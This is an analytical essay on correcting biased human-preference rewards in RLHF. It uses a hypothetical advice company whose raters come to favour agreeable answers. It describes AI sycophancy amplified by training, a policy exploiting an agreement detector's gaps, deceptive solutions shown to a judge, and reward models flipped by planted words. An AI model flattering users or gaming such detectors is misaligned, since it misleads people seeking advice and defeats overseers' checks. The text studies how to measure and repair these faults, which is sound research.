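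## Revising the learned preferences by reflective equilibrium

Suppose the advice company finds that its experienced raters choose the agreeing answer more often than newcomers do, by a margin too large to be chance. It still doesn't know which group judges better, but it can use reflective equilibrium to work towards an answer.

The company would first describe what its preference model rewards. It would then collect considered judgements on test cases, propose principles that might account for them, and revise the judgements or the principles where the two conflict. People who took no part in the revision would check the result, so the company has to reserve some cases for them. For example, it could write 200 test cases, use 100 for the revision and keep the other 100 for the check.

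### Putting the learned preferences into words

Developers can't tell from a preference model's scores what it rewards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to turn a set of comparisons into a short list of principles. The method reverses Constitutional AI, which starts from written principles.

A language model reads each comparison and the rater's choice, then suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to every comparison. The researchers count how often each principle gives the rater's choice, how often it gives the opposite and how often it is irrelevant. They discard principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of comparisons. They rank the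 rest by agreements with the raters minus disagreements, and the top few form the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues tested a constitution by giving it to an AI annotator and measuring how often the annotator's choices matched the original ones. They began with three artificial datasets, each with 30 pairs built from three known rules. The first used neutral rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the second used rules that language models already tend to follow, such as preferring truthful answers, and the third reversed the second set's rules. Constitutions improved agreement on the neutral and reversed sets, and often closely matched the rules behind the data.

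The researchers then used AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons that four people had each rated. They extracted constitutions from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched the human choices about as often with a constitution as without one. When the researchers reversed all the ratings, the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with them from 27 to 66 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed ratings, even with the constitutions GPT-4o had written.

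The reversed ratings provide the better test, because an AI annotator that already favours the same answers as the raters will reproduce their choices whatever principles it receives. If the advice company's annotator favours answers that agree with the user, almost any constitution will seem to explain the ratings. The company should therefore measure how often the annotator matches the raters with the constitution, without it, and with one principle reversed. Even a constitution that passes is only one possible summary, because a different list of principles might reproduce the choices equally well.

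The 10 per cent threshold can also hide a serious bias. Suppose 80 of 1,000 comparisons concern family disputes, and raters choose the answer that takes the user's side in 76 of them. The filter removes the principle "in family disputes, take the user's side" because it applies to only 8 per cent of the data. Running the method separately on each topic would avoid this.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal representation of a text into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The nonzero numbers often correspond to features that a person can name. Across seven datasets, they identified a small number of readable features that help explain raters' choices. A related paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts accounted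 for much of the preference signal in each of six widely used datasets. One example is a preference for answers with several paragraphs and headers.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Most pairs in the advice company's second round contain two supportive answers, so a description of those ratings might not mention support. The preference model could still have a strong preference about support from earlier data or its initial training.

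### Checking the description

A description can predict raters' choices and still be wrong about what the preference model responds to. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four preference models for such a fault. It calls a model unstable on a pair of answers if the model ranks them correctly, then reverses the ranking after a change that affects neither the meaning nor people's preference.

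The researchers produced such reversals by finding the words that most affected each score and having GPT-4o replace them with similar ones until the ranking flipped. They also added a warning to the better answer and a line calling the worse answer helpful and safe. This change is less clearly neutral, since a reader could reasonably take a warning seriously. One planted word in the prompt was enough to flip the ranking in a model trained on deliberately corrupted data.

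They then trained classifiers to recognise pairs whose ranking had flipped. For paraphrased pairs in a safety dataset, classifiers that used the preference models' raw internal activity were 51 to 56 per cent accurate, close to guessing. With features from a sparse autoencoder, accuracy was 92 to 95 per cent, and on a dataset of factual questions it was 79 to 96 per cent. Repairing the scores was harder. The method with the best overall results restored the right ranking for at least 81 per cent of the safety pairs with added phrases, but for only a fifth to two-thirds of the paraphrased ones, depending on the model.

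The advice company can run a simpler version of this test by rewording high-scoring answers without changing the advice. If the score falls sharply when "I'm behind you on this" becomes "you have my support", the model is rewarding a phrase, and the principle "support the user's plan" is a poor description of the model.

Another check is to ask raters whether a description of their preferences fits them, but their approval can mislead. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a system that describes one person's preferences in words and lets her edit the description. A language model writes reasons for choosing each of two options, then condenses the reasons from many pairs into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. A preference model learns how much each dimension matters to the person.

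The researchers tested the system with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Everyone made 20 choices. After each choice, one group saw three statements about what that choice implied and could keep or remove each one. A second group could change the strength of each statement, for example from "like" to "indifferent". A third group only made choices.

For people who only made choices, the named dimensions predicted choices more accurately than the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Editing raised accuracy further in three of the four tests, by 2.3 to 4.5 points. In the fourth, where people kept or removed statements about films, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Yet these people clearly preferred the summaries that used their edits, and rated the predictions based on them as more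 accurate.

Even if a rater at the advice company approves of the summary "you value practical warmth", the company should therefore check whether the summary predicts her choices in new cases. The company may also need better dimensions than this method provides. The dimensions for answers written by language models captured only 6 per cent of the variation between options, compared with 15 to 17 per cent for dilemmas, films and wines, and the researchers did not test them on people.

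### Collecting considered judgements

The company next asks people to judge the 100 revision cases. These people need to know the user's circumstances, have enough time and have no reason to please the company. The company should ask long-serving raters, newcomers and some members of the reference panel, and keep each group's judgements separate. Otherwise the group with the most exposure could decide the result just by being the largest.

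People who have spent months choosing between two answers may find it hard to say what they value. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to help people express their values through conversation. In their first study, 21 participants defined "respectful" behaviour in a simple game. Four agents, each of which owns an orchard, share a grid of apples and rubbish. The participant judges one agent, which earns points for picking apples.

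*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that shows a participant varied recordings of an agent. She explains in a few sentences whether the agent is being respectful in each. A language model then guesses what she is basing her judgements on and suggests other things she might consider. In one example, the system tells a participant that she seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and asks whether it also matters if the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples. She can then judge the first recordings again.

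Next, the system asks about a recording it finds hard to classify. If p is the probability it gives to "respectful" and 1 − p the probability it gives to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

1 − |p − (1 − p)|,

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the system is sure. After the conversation, the language model reads the whole exchange and uses it to judge new recordings. It thus serves as a preference model for that one person.

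In a second study, nine participants used the system to explain how a self-driving car should choose between harming different people. In both studies, participants then labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers compared several ways of predicting those labels.

| | Respect in the apple game | Self-driving car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Agreement between participants (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.34 | 0.46 |
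| Accuracy with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with explanations but no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a small network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Participants who went back to the first examples | 7 | 1 |

Reflective dialogue beat explanations alone in both studies, though the second result is uncertain because there were so few participants (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 27 points). Dialogue also beat the networks in the apple game, but networks trained on plain labels did better by 12 to 14 points in the car dilemmas, where participants agreed more. The method therefore seems most useful when people disagree and each can supply only a few labels. All the participants came from one university and none was older than 39. The 2024 paper describes the same system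 and the same numbers of participants, so it doesn't count as independent support.

### Does the interviewer steer the reflection?

A language model that suggests things to consider may also change what people think. In interviews after the apple game, five participants said the system's suggestions led them to reconsider their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues treat this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well have been one.

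But their accuracy figures can't show whether the dialogue helped participants reflect or steered them, because participants labelled the test scenarios after it. Suppose the system suggested that picking up rubbish was respectful and a participant adopted the idea. Her labels would then follow it, and the language model would predict them well because its input included the suggestion. The comparison method had no record of the suggestion and would do worse. This could happen whether the participant had come to understand her own values better or had adopted the system's.

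Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants also had some guidance. Before the main task, they practised applying the system's dimensions to five examples, with immediate feedback on whether they were right. Those who could adjust the strength of a statement started from the model's guess, which may have influenced them as a pre-selected answer can influence a rater.

In their 2024 study of the moral graph, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot ask 500 Americans how an AI should respond to someone in a difficult situation. The chatbot helped each participant write a card describing what they thought deserved attention. Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another and judged whether each person had become wiser. When enough participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph shows which values participants considered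 wiser in a given situation, without a vote on the final answer.

Most participants felt that the process represented them well, which is useful evidence that they accepted it. But people also approved of film summaries that predicted their choices no better. The chatbot helps word the cards, so it could make different people's values look more alike than they are.

The advice company can measure steering by randomly varying what its interviewer suggests. In one group, the interviewer suggests considering whether the answer covers the main risks, and in another, whether it respects the user's confidence in her plan. A third group answers open questions written by a person, with no suggestions. If 60 per cent of the first group adopt a principle about risks and only 35 per cent of the second do, much of the principle's support depends on what the interviewer suggests. The company can rely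 more on principles that are popular in all three groups. It should also avoid using a model related to its own assistant as the interviewer, because the standard of good advice the assistant has learned is part of what the company is trying to examine.

### Finding conflicts and revising either side

Suppose the first principle in the constitution the company extracted from its ratings is "prefer the answer that supports the user's plan". The interviews produced a competing principle, "make sure the user has faced the main risks". For each revision case, the company records what each principle implies, what people judged on reflection, and which answer the preference model scores higher.

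When the principles and the considered judgements all support one answer but the preference model scores the other higher, the model's scores are probably wrong, and the company adds the case to a list for correction. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the company has to decide which one to change.

One user plans to put all her savings into her brother's café with nothing in writing. The principle "support the user's plan" favours the encouraging answer, but nearly everyone in all three groups wants the assistant to warn her. This agreement among people with different exposure is a good reason to change the principle. The company replaces it with "name the serious risks the user hasn't mentioned, then help with her plan".

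Another user has already signed a lease and wants help opening by spring. Under the new principle, the assistant would explain the dangers of leases even though this user can no longer avoid the lease. Participants find that pointless, so the company limits the principle to risks the user can still do something about.

In a third case, a user with two children and no savings wants to resign tomorrow. Newcomers prefer a warning, while long-serving raters prefer the encouraging answer. This time the company suspects the long-serving raters' judgement, so it shows them the case again without saying which way the user leans. Most of them now choose the warning. Their first judgement apparently depended on the answer agreeing with the user, so the company sets it aside and keeps the principle. If they had still chosen encouragement and given a reason, such as a job offer the user had mentioned,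 the company would have had to consider changing the principle again.

The company should record the reason for each change before it calculates how the change affects the assistant's scores or popularity. It should also look for support outside the ratings, as the independence constraint requires. A debt adviser's records of what happens to people who resign without savings would help in the third case.

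### Scoring the alternatives

Some conflicts leave the company with two positions that each seem reasonable. The company can use a formal model of reflective equilibrium that Beisbart, Betz and Brun proposed in 2021 to see what the choice between the positions depends on. The model scores a set of principles together with a set of commitments, which are the judgements a person currently accepts.

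Account measures how well the principles fit the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few simple principles imply a great deal. Faithfulness measures how far the current commitments preserve the ones the person started with. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is

w_A × account + w_S × systematicity + w_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to one. In the model, a person alternates between choosing the best principles for her commitments and choosing the best commitments for her principles. She stops when neither changes.

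Suppose the company is deciding whether to keep treating agreement with the user as valuable in itself. If it does, it can preserve all the initial commitments, but its principles will need several exceptions. The principles would be simpler without this value, but the company would have to give up some of those commitments.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
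|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep agreement as a value | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Reject it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Which position is better depends on the weights. Both have the same account score, so only faithfulness and systematicity matter. Keeping agreement scores 0.4 higher on faithfulness and 0.3 lower on systematicity, so it is better whenever the weight on faithfulness is more than three-quarters of the weight on systematicity. The company can't determine from the ratings what that ratio should be.

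The starting commitments can matter even more. Keeping agreement has a faithfulness of 1.0 in the table because the company started from its current raters' judgements. If it started from judgements made before exposure, and these mostly rejected agreement as a value, the two faithfulness scores might be reversed. Rejecting agreement would then win under both sets of weights, by 0.90 to 0.69 and by 0.87 to 0.71. When training has changed the initial judgements, a high weight on faithfulness favours keeping the change. The company should run the calculation from both starting points and treat a position that wins from only one as unsettled.

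The scores in this example are invented, and real principles would be hard to score so exactly. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues note in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) that formal models of reflective equilibrium have so far used very simple sets of beliefs, usually without any learning.

### When coherence preserves an error

Qiu and colleagues studied a related process, in which a language model revises its answers to many questions until they fit together, without any new labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

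log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ given all the earlier answers),

where each P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The total is always zero or less, and it is closer to zero when each answer is easy to predict from the others. To raise it, the method picks a question at random, has the model answer it again with all its other current answers in view, and repeats.

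Making a model's answers fit together can improve their accuracy. On sets of 100 school mathematics problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent on average over 40 rounds. On 200 problems outside those sets, it rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Fitting the answers together favours correct methods because a correct method for one problem helps with others, while mistakes tend to differ from one another.

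Coherence also helped a weak AI judge to recognise deception. The researchers had GPT-5 write honest solutions to harder mathematics problems, along with wrong but convincing ones. The judge gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it assessed solutions one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much better related solutions fitted together than their separate probabilities would suggest. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so a model's genuine mistakes might be harder to find this way.

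The theory behind the method shows why it might not help the advice company. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and the bound is highest when the starting model is as close as possible to the source of the correct answers. If training has moved the starting model away from good judgement, coherence is measured against the wrong standard. Qiu and colleagues stress that the bound doesn't prove the method better than its rivals in practice, and that they haven't compared the methods.

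Suppose an AI model judges the café case and a similar one about retraining as a nurse, and gives a probability of 0.5 to warning both users, 0.3 to encouraging both, and 0.1 to each mixed result. Warning both has a coherence of −1, encouraging both −1.74 and a mixed result −3.32, so the search favours warning both. If further training on the raters' choices swaps the first two probabilities, it favours encouraging both. Both results are consistent, and nothing in the search shows that anything has gone wrong.

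Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a language model's training data already rules out most of these, but they leave open whether it determines a single right answer. The reply is convincing for facts about leases, because a false claim about them will conflict with much else in the training data. It is weaker for the idea that a good adviser agrees with people, because few facts contradict it.

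Their own results suggest that training on human preferences makes the problem worse. They used several models to measure the coherence of answers from eight other models, and compared the results with those eight models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote between answers. As the measuring models grew larger, the match improved most for those that had only learned to predict text, and the trend was least favourable for those also trained with human feedback. However, LMArena ratings are themselves human preferences, so this comparison is a poor test of truth. If users everywhere favour answers that agree with them, the comparison would count agreement as quality.

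Whether coherence corrects errors depends mainly on whether they are independent or shared across cases. Suppose ten cases depend on the same question, such as whether to mention a clause that lets the landlord end the lease early. If each judgement has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, five or more will be wrong less than once in 500 times. The revision will nearly always reach the right principle and correct the few mistakes. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a shared bias makes all ten judgements wrong. The average error rate is the same, but when the bias is present, no case conflicts with it, so the revision leaves every mistake in place.

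The company can use this contrast to test its own procedure. It takes cases about lease law with known answers and reverses a tenth of the judgements, scattered across the set. In a second set, it reverses every judgement about one kind of clause. A team that doesn't know about the changes then tries to reach an equilibrium for each set. If the team corrects the scattered errors but keeps the consistent ones until someone gives it the text of the law, the company has learned how much its method depends on outside evidence. No such text exists for agreement bias, and the nearest substitute is the judgement of people with less exposure.

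### Stopping and checking the result

The company should set a stopping rule before it starts revising, because otherwise the team may continue until it likes the result. It could stop once 30 cases in a row that the team has not seen before lead to no change. If a tenth of all cases still required a revision, 30 in a row would lead to no change only about 4 per cent of the time.

More revision can also make things worse. In the mathematics experiment, each run's accuracy peaked at 46 per cent on average, typically around round 20, and ended at 36 per cent. Some of that peak is luck, because the researchers picked out each run's best round afterwards, but they also saw text become less natural after many rounds. In early trials, some runs collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. The researchers reduced this by generating half of the new answers from the original material alone. The company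 could similarly have the team reread the original judgements before each pass, so that the team doesn't work only from its latest revisions.

Several patterns would suggest that the revision is failing.

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The team always changes the judgement and never the principle, or the reverse | It has treated one side as fixed | Ask a second team to argue for the other change |
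| Most discarded judgements come from one group | The revision is removing a point of view | Repeat it with that group's judgements restored |
| The principles gain an exception for almost every case | They describe the judgements without explaining them | Test them on new cases before adding more exceptions |
| People approve of the principles more, but the principles predict their judgements no better | The wording has become more appealing | Judge the principles by their predictions |
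| Teams that see the cases in a different order reach different principles | The result depends on the route | Go back to the point where the teams separated |

When the team stops revising, the company opens the 100 reserved cases and finds those in which the old and revised principles imply different answers. Suppose there are 30. The company asks new members of the reference panel, who have not seen either set of principles, to choose between the two answers in each case. If most of them side with the revised principles in 19 cases and with the old ones in 11, the evidence is weak, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if neither set were better. The company should have reserved 200 cases. At the same rate of disagreement, 60 of them would separate the two sets of principles, and if those cases were independent, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 22 would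 occur by chance only about one time in 20.

If the panel sides with the old principles, the team can resume its work, but it will need new cases and new people for the next check. If the panel divides and both sides have consistent reasons, more passes probably won't resolve the disagreement. The company should then record both positions and where they diverge, and avoid correcting the reward as though the panel had settled on one.

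## Correcting the reward used in training

The advice company's experienced raters chose the agreeing answer in 62 per cent of anchor comparisons, while newcomers chose it in 53 per cent. Suppose the company concludes that the experienced raters now favour agreement too much. It still has to correct the scores that train the policy. It could change the ratings, change how much each rating counts, or adjust the scores directly. Each method assumes the error is in a different place.

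### How training enlarges a small bias

Win rates of 62 and 53 per cent correspond to score gaps of 0.49 and 0.12. If the newcomers are right, a preference model fitted to the experienced raters' choices overvalues the agreeing answer by 0.37. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that, in policy training, a shift of Δ in the score gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δ/β). For a shift of 0.37, that factor is about 1.4 when β is 1 and about 40 when β is 0.1.

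If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, a model trained on the experienced raters' scores gives the agreeing answer about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for one trained on the newcomers' scores. The 9-point difference between the two groups of raters therefore reduces the cautious answer's share from 23 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

A real policy can give many answers, with many different scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement in general. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's stance and 0 if it does not. In the formula for the trained policy, Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's answers, so the trained policy's rate of agreement is the average of A × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting rate, which is the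 average of A, leaves

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's answers, which is positive when A and exp(r/β) tend to be high together. Training increases agreement if this covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β in these formulas.)

Because A is either 0 or 1, the change also equals

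p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among the answers that agree and those that don't. If the starting policy almost always or almost never agrees, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training usually changes little.

Comparing the two groups' average scores is enough when β is large, but a few very high scores can decide the outcome when β is small. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of the other answers score 0 and 10% score 2. The agreeing answers have the higher average, and training with β = 1 makes them more common. Training with β = 0.1 makes them rarer, because the policy concentrates on the few answers that score 2. The company should therefore calculate m₁ and m₀ at the β it will use, rather than rely on average scores alone.

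### What each repair assumes

| Repair | Assumption | Effect on a bias that every rater shares |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling comparisons | The company has a better source of labels than the original raters | Removes it only if the new source does not share it |
| Adding a term for each rater | The raters' average is right | Leaves it in the scores |
| Giving recent ratings more weight | The newest preferences are the right ones | Strengthens it if it is recent |
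| Comparing only ratings made close together | A rater's standard is steady over short periods, and later shifts affect all answers alike | Leaves it in the scores |
| Subtracting a penalty for agreement | The company can recognise unwarranted agreement and knows how much to subtract | Removes as much as the chosen reference implies |

### Relabelling or removing ratings

To reduce how often experienced raters choose the agreeing answer from 62 to 53 per cent, the company would have to reverse about 15 per cent of those choices. Reversing them at random would correct the average but could miss the errors. For example, the raters may overvalue agreement in family disputes but judge savings plans well. A better method would be to have newcomers or the reference panel rate a sample of the same pairs and use their choices as the new labels. The company can afford only a limited number of new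 ratings, so it should start with the topics on which the groups differ most.

Deleting the suspect ratings takes less work, but it can introduce the opposite error. If the company removed every choice favouring agreement, only choices favouring caution would remain, and the preference model would learn that agreement always loses. Counting each agreeing choice as 0.69 of a rating would produce the newcomers' score gap of 0.12, since 0.69 is exp(−0.37).

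*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) gives some evidence on what is lost by deleting comparisons in which the preferred answer conflicts with a separate score that training is supposed to hold steady. Ordinary training raised the probability of the answers people preferred. When all the conflicting pairs were removed, only 7 to 41 per cent of that gain remained on four datasets, and on a fifth dataset the probability fell below its starting point. Keeping the pairs at full weight moved the separate score in one direction and removing them moved it in the other, so the paper recommends a weight in between.

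### Adding a term for each rater

Some raters are more generous than others, and some use more of the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for both when people score answers from 0 to 100. The method predicts rater j's score as

aⱼ × r + bⱼ,

where r is the preference model's score, the slope aⱼ is how strongly the rater's scores respond to r, and the offset bⱼ is how generous she is. A handful of ratings gives poor estimates of these numbers, so Raj moves each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters:

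final estimate = ω × (her own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is how much raters truly vary, and V is the sampling variance of a rater's own estimate. A rater with few ratings has a large V and a small ω, so her final estimate stays close to the average.

For 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, this correction reduced the typical error in predicting new scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which improve predictions even if someone scrambles the preference model's scores. The correction did not change how often the model ranked two answers correctly, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number leave the order the same.

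The advice company collects comparisons, so an offset for generosity would cancel out. It would need a term bⱼ for each rater's leaning towards agreement:

P(rater j picks the agreeing answer) = sigmoid(d + bⱼ),

where d is the true score gap that the company wants to find. Take three raters who choose the agreeing answer 53, 62 and 70 per cent of the time, so that their values of d + bⱼ are 0.12, 0.49 and 0.85. If the company assumes that leanings average zero, it gets d = 0.49 and leanings of −0.37, 0 and 0.36. But d = 0.12 with leanings of 0, 0.37 and 0.73 gives exactly the same probabilities. The company can add any number to d and subtract it from every leaning without changing the fit, so no quantity of ratings from these people can show which solution is right.

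Statisticians choose among equivalent solutions by convention. For example, *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which fits an offset and a slope for each clinician who rated answers about mental healthcare, makes the answer scores for each question sum to zero. This makes the solution unique but provides no evidence about a bias that all the raters share. More detailed ratings would not reveal a shared bias either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers need rankings of at least three answers, rather than pairwise choices, to learn the mix of preferences among different types of rater, but even complete rankings would contain a bias that every type has.

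The company can use an outside reference to determine d. If it assumes that newcomers have no leaning on average, their choices give d = 0.12, and the experienced raters' average leaning is 0.37. The company has to defend that assumption with evidence from outside the fitted model.

Moving estimates towards the average can also hide the people whose judgements the company most needs. Suppose the panel's average gap is 0.49 because nearly everyone on it is experienced. A newcomer with a gap of 0.12 and an ω of 0.3 gets an estimate of 0.38, which is much closer to the panel's average than to her own gap. In Raj's test, predictions worsened for 28 per cent of raters, and he recommends auditing minority raters separately when their views matter to a decision.

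Raj also relabelled comparisons with the corrected scores and trained new policies on them. Accuracy on raters the policies had not learned from rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But these raters came from the same dataset, so any bias shared by all the raters would be scored as correct in this test.

### Giving recent ratings more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, reduce the influence of outdated ratings with non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons but discounts the older ones. If T is the present and t is when a rater made a comparison, NS-DPO multiplies the usual loss for that comparison by

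γ^(T − t − 1).

The discount γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 20 steps older than the latest counts for about 36 per cent as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary direct preference optimisation. An answer's score in this loss is the reward implicit in the policy, which is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its starting probability.

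Son and colleagues simulated drift because they needed to know when it happened. In one test they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps, labelled the early ones with one preference model and the later ones with another, and trained Llama 2 on the result. NS-DPO did best when the switch was recent and reversed most of the labels, beating methods that treated all comparisons alike by up to 20 percentage points. It matched them when there was no drift. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians, and NS-DPO was over 60 per cent accurate, compared with about 55 per cent for the other methods.

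In all these tests, the researchers judged the policy by the newest preferences, which they say they treat as the most important. This makes sense if people have learned something or society has changed, but it makes matters worse when the recent change is the distortion. Suppose the agreeing answer's win rate at the advice company rose evenly from 50 per cent in round 1 to 54, 58 and 62 in the next three rounds. The average is 56 per cent with equal weights, and 59 per cent if each round counts twice as much as the one before. With β = 0.1, this change in weighting raises the share of agreeing answers after training from 92 to about 97.5 per cent.

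Later work tries to forget more selectively. *PEARL* (2026) studies cases where only some users' preferences drift. In one simulation, three-quarters of users gradually reversed their preferences over three periods. Every method's performance fell during the change, but *PEARL* recovered and finished 3.6 points ahead of a simpler method. Here too, the changed preferences were the correct target. A method that adapts to them would also adapt to raters whom the assistant had influenced.

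Giving old ratings more weight would reduce the distortion but would also discard legitimate changes, such as raters' growing caution in a recession. The company could instead give a rating less weight the more of the policy's answers the rater had read. Newcomers' latest ratings would then keep their full weight.

### Comparing only ratings made close together

A rater who becomes stricter may score a good answer today lower than a poor one last month. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, avoid this by comparing only scores that a person gave within a few seconds of each other. Their data came from 50 people who continuously scored an AI agent's behaviour as they watched it learn three visual games. Similar behaviour received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen think this is because people rewarded exploration at first and expected more purposeful play later, but inattention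 could produce the same pattern.

They took windows of ten consecutive scores, about five seconds of play, and turned every pair within a window into a comparison. If two scores differed by less than 5 per cent of the scale, they recorded no preference. They then fitted a preference model for each person and used it to keep training the agent after that person had left.

With the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, this method beat a model fitted to the raw scores in all three games. Dropping either the windows or the no-preference margin made the results worse. With all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than raw scores in one game. Ji and Chen therefore also had all 50 preference models vote on each comparison and used the normalised vote as the label. This worked well with both groups, and better than recording only the majority's choice. Voting reduces individual errors but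 not a shared bias.

If the advice company's raters scored answers one at a time, the company could compare only scores given within a short window. A rater might give the supportive answer 70 and the cautious one 65 in March, then become stricter and give them 60 and 55 in June. Comparing March's cautious answer with June's supportive one would reverse her preference, but comparing scores from the same month would not. If she had instead come to value agreement, she might give them 75 and 60 in June. The gap between her June scores would then be 15 points instead of 5, and no choice of window would reduce it. The company's pairwise ratings have the same limitation, because raters judge both answers together.

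### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The company could also leave the ratings unchanged and lower the scores of answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for prompts in which the user's stance is false. They require the trained policy to agree with the user no more often than the starting policy does. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the ordinary trained policy in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

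The solution subtracts a penalty λ (lambda) from the score of every agreeing answer to the prompt. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β). Agreement stays at its starting rate when the result equals m₀, so

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if training would not have increased agreement in the first place. In the café case, the agreeing answer scores 0.49 more than the cautious one, so m₁/m₀ is exp(0.49/0.1) and λ is 0.49. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would be expensive, and the result might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

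Shapira and colleagues tested their explanation of how training increases sycophancy, but not the minimal penalty they propose. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Public preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the highest-scoring of several replies from another model was picked, agreement rose with the number of replies on those prompts and fell on the rest. The agreeing and corrective replies were written under different instructions, so some of the difference in scores may reflect a confident or encouraging style. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy, but nobody has yet measured whether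 the minimal penalty preserves more of training's benefits than cruder penalties do.

The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which could be an AI judge, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Agreement can be hard to detect because people often imply their stance, and an answer can support it by what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a detector may exploit its mistakes. Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of the starting policy's agreeing answers and never flags a cautious one. With β = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.49, the trained policy still agrees about 96 per cent of the time, mostly in ways the detector misses. Even if the detector catches 99 per cent, the policy agrees about 70 per cent of the time instead of the intended 50.

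Recognising agreement is not enough, because some agreement is correct. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) argues that a single score rewards giving in to a user against the evidence as much as agreeing with her because the evidence supports her, and proposes splitting the reward into parts. For factual claims, the company can check whether the user is right, but the café plan is neither true nor false. To apply the penalty there, the company has to rely on the principles it reached by reflective equilibrium, such as naming serious risks the user has not mentioned. A detector could then penalise only support that omits those risks.

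*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) scores a group of a model's own answers against one another, so it needs neither labels nor a detector. Some versions reduced sycophancy on the one dataset tested. The reward favours the answer that the model's knowledge best supports, so it would preserve errors in that knowledge. An assistant trained on several rounds of biased ratings may also be a poor source for how much an adviser should agree with the person being advised.

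### The choice of reference

How much to subtract depends on the standard the company wants to restore. The table assumes β = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives both answers equally often.

| Reference | Amount subtracted | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced raters' preferences | 0 | 99% |
| Newcomers' preferences | 0.37 | 77% |
| Newcomers' win rate as the policy's target frequency | 0.48 | 53% |
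| Starting policy, or round 1 raters' preferences | 0.49 | 50% |

Subtracting 0.37 restores the newcomers' standard but does not make the policy neutral, because the newcomers slightly prefer the agreeing answer and training enlarges that preference too. Using the starting policy as the reference does not guarantee neutrality either. If the company starts each round from the previous round's policy, and that policy already agrees 80 per cent of the time, Shapira and colleagues' correction would keep it at 80 per cent.

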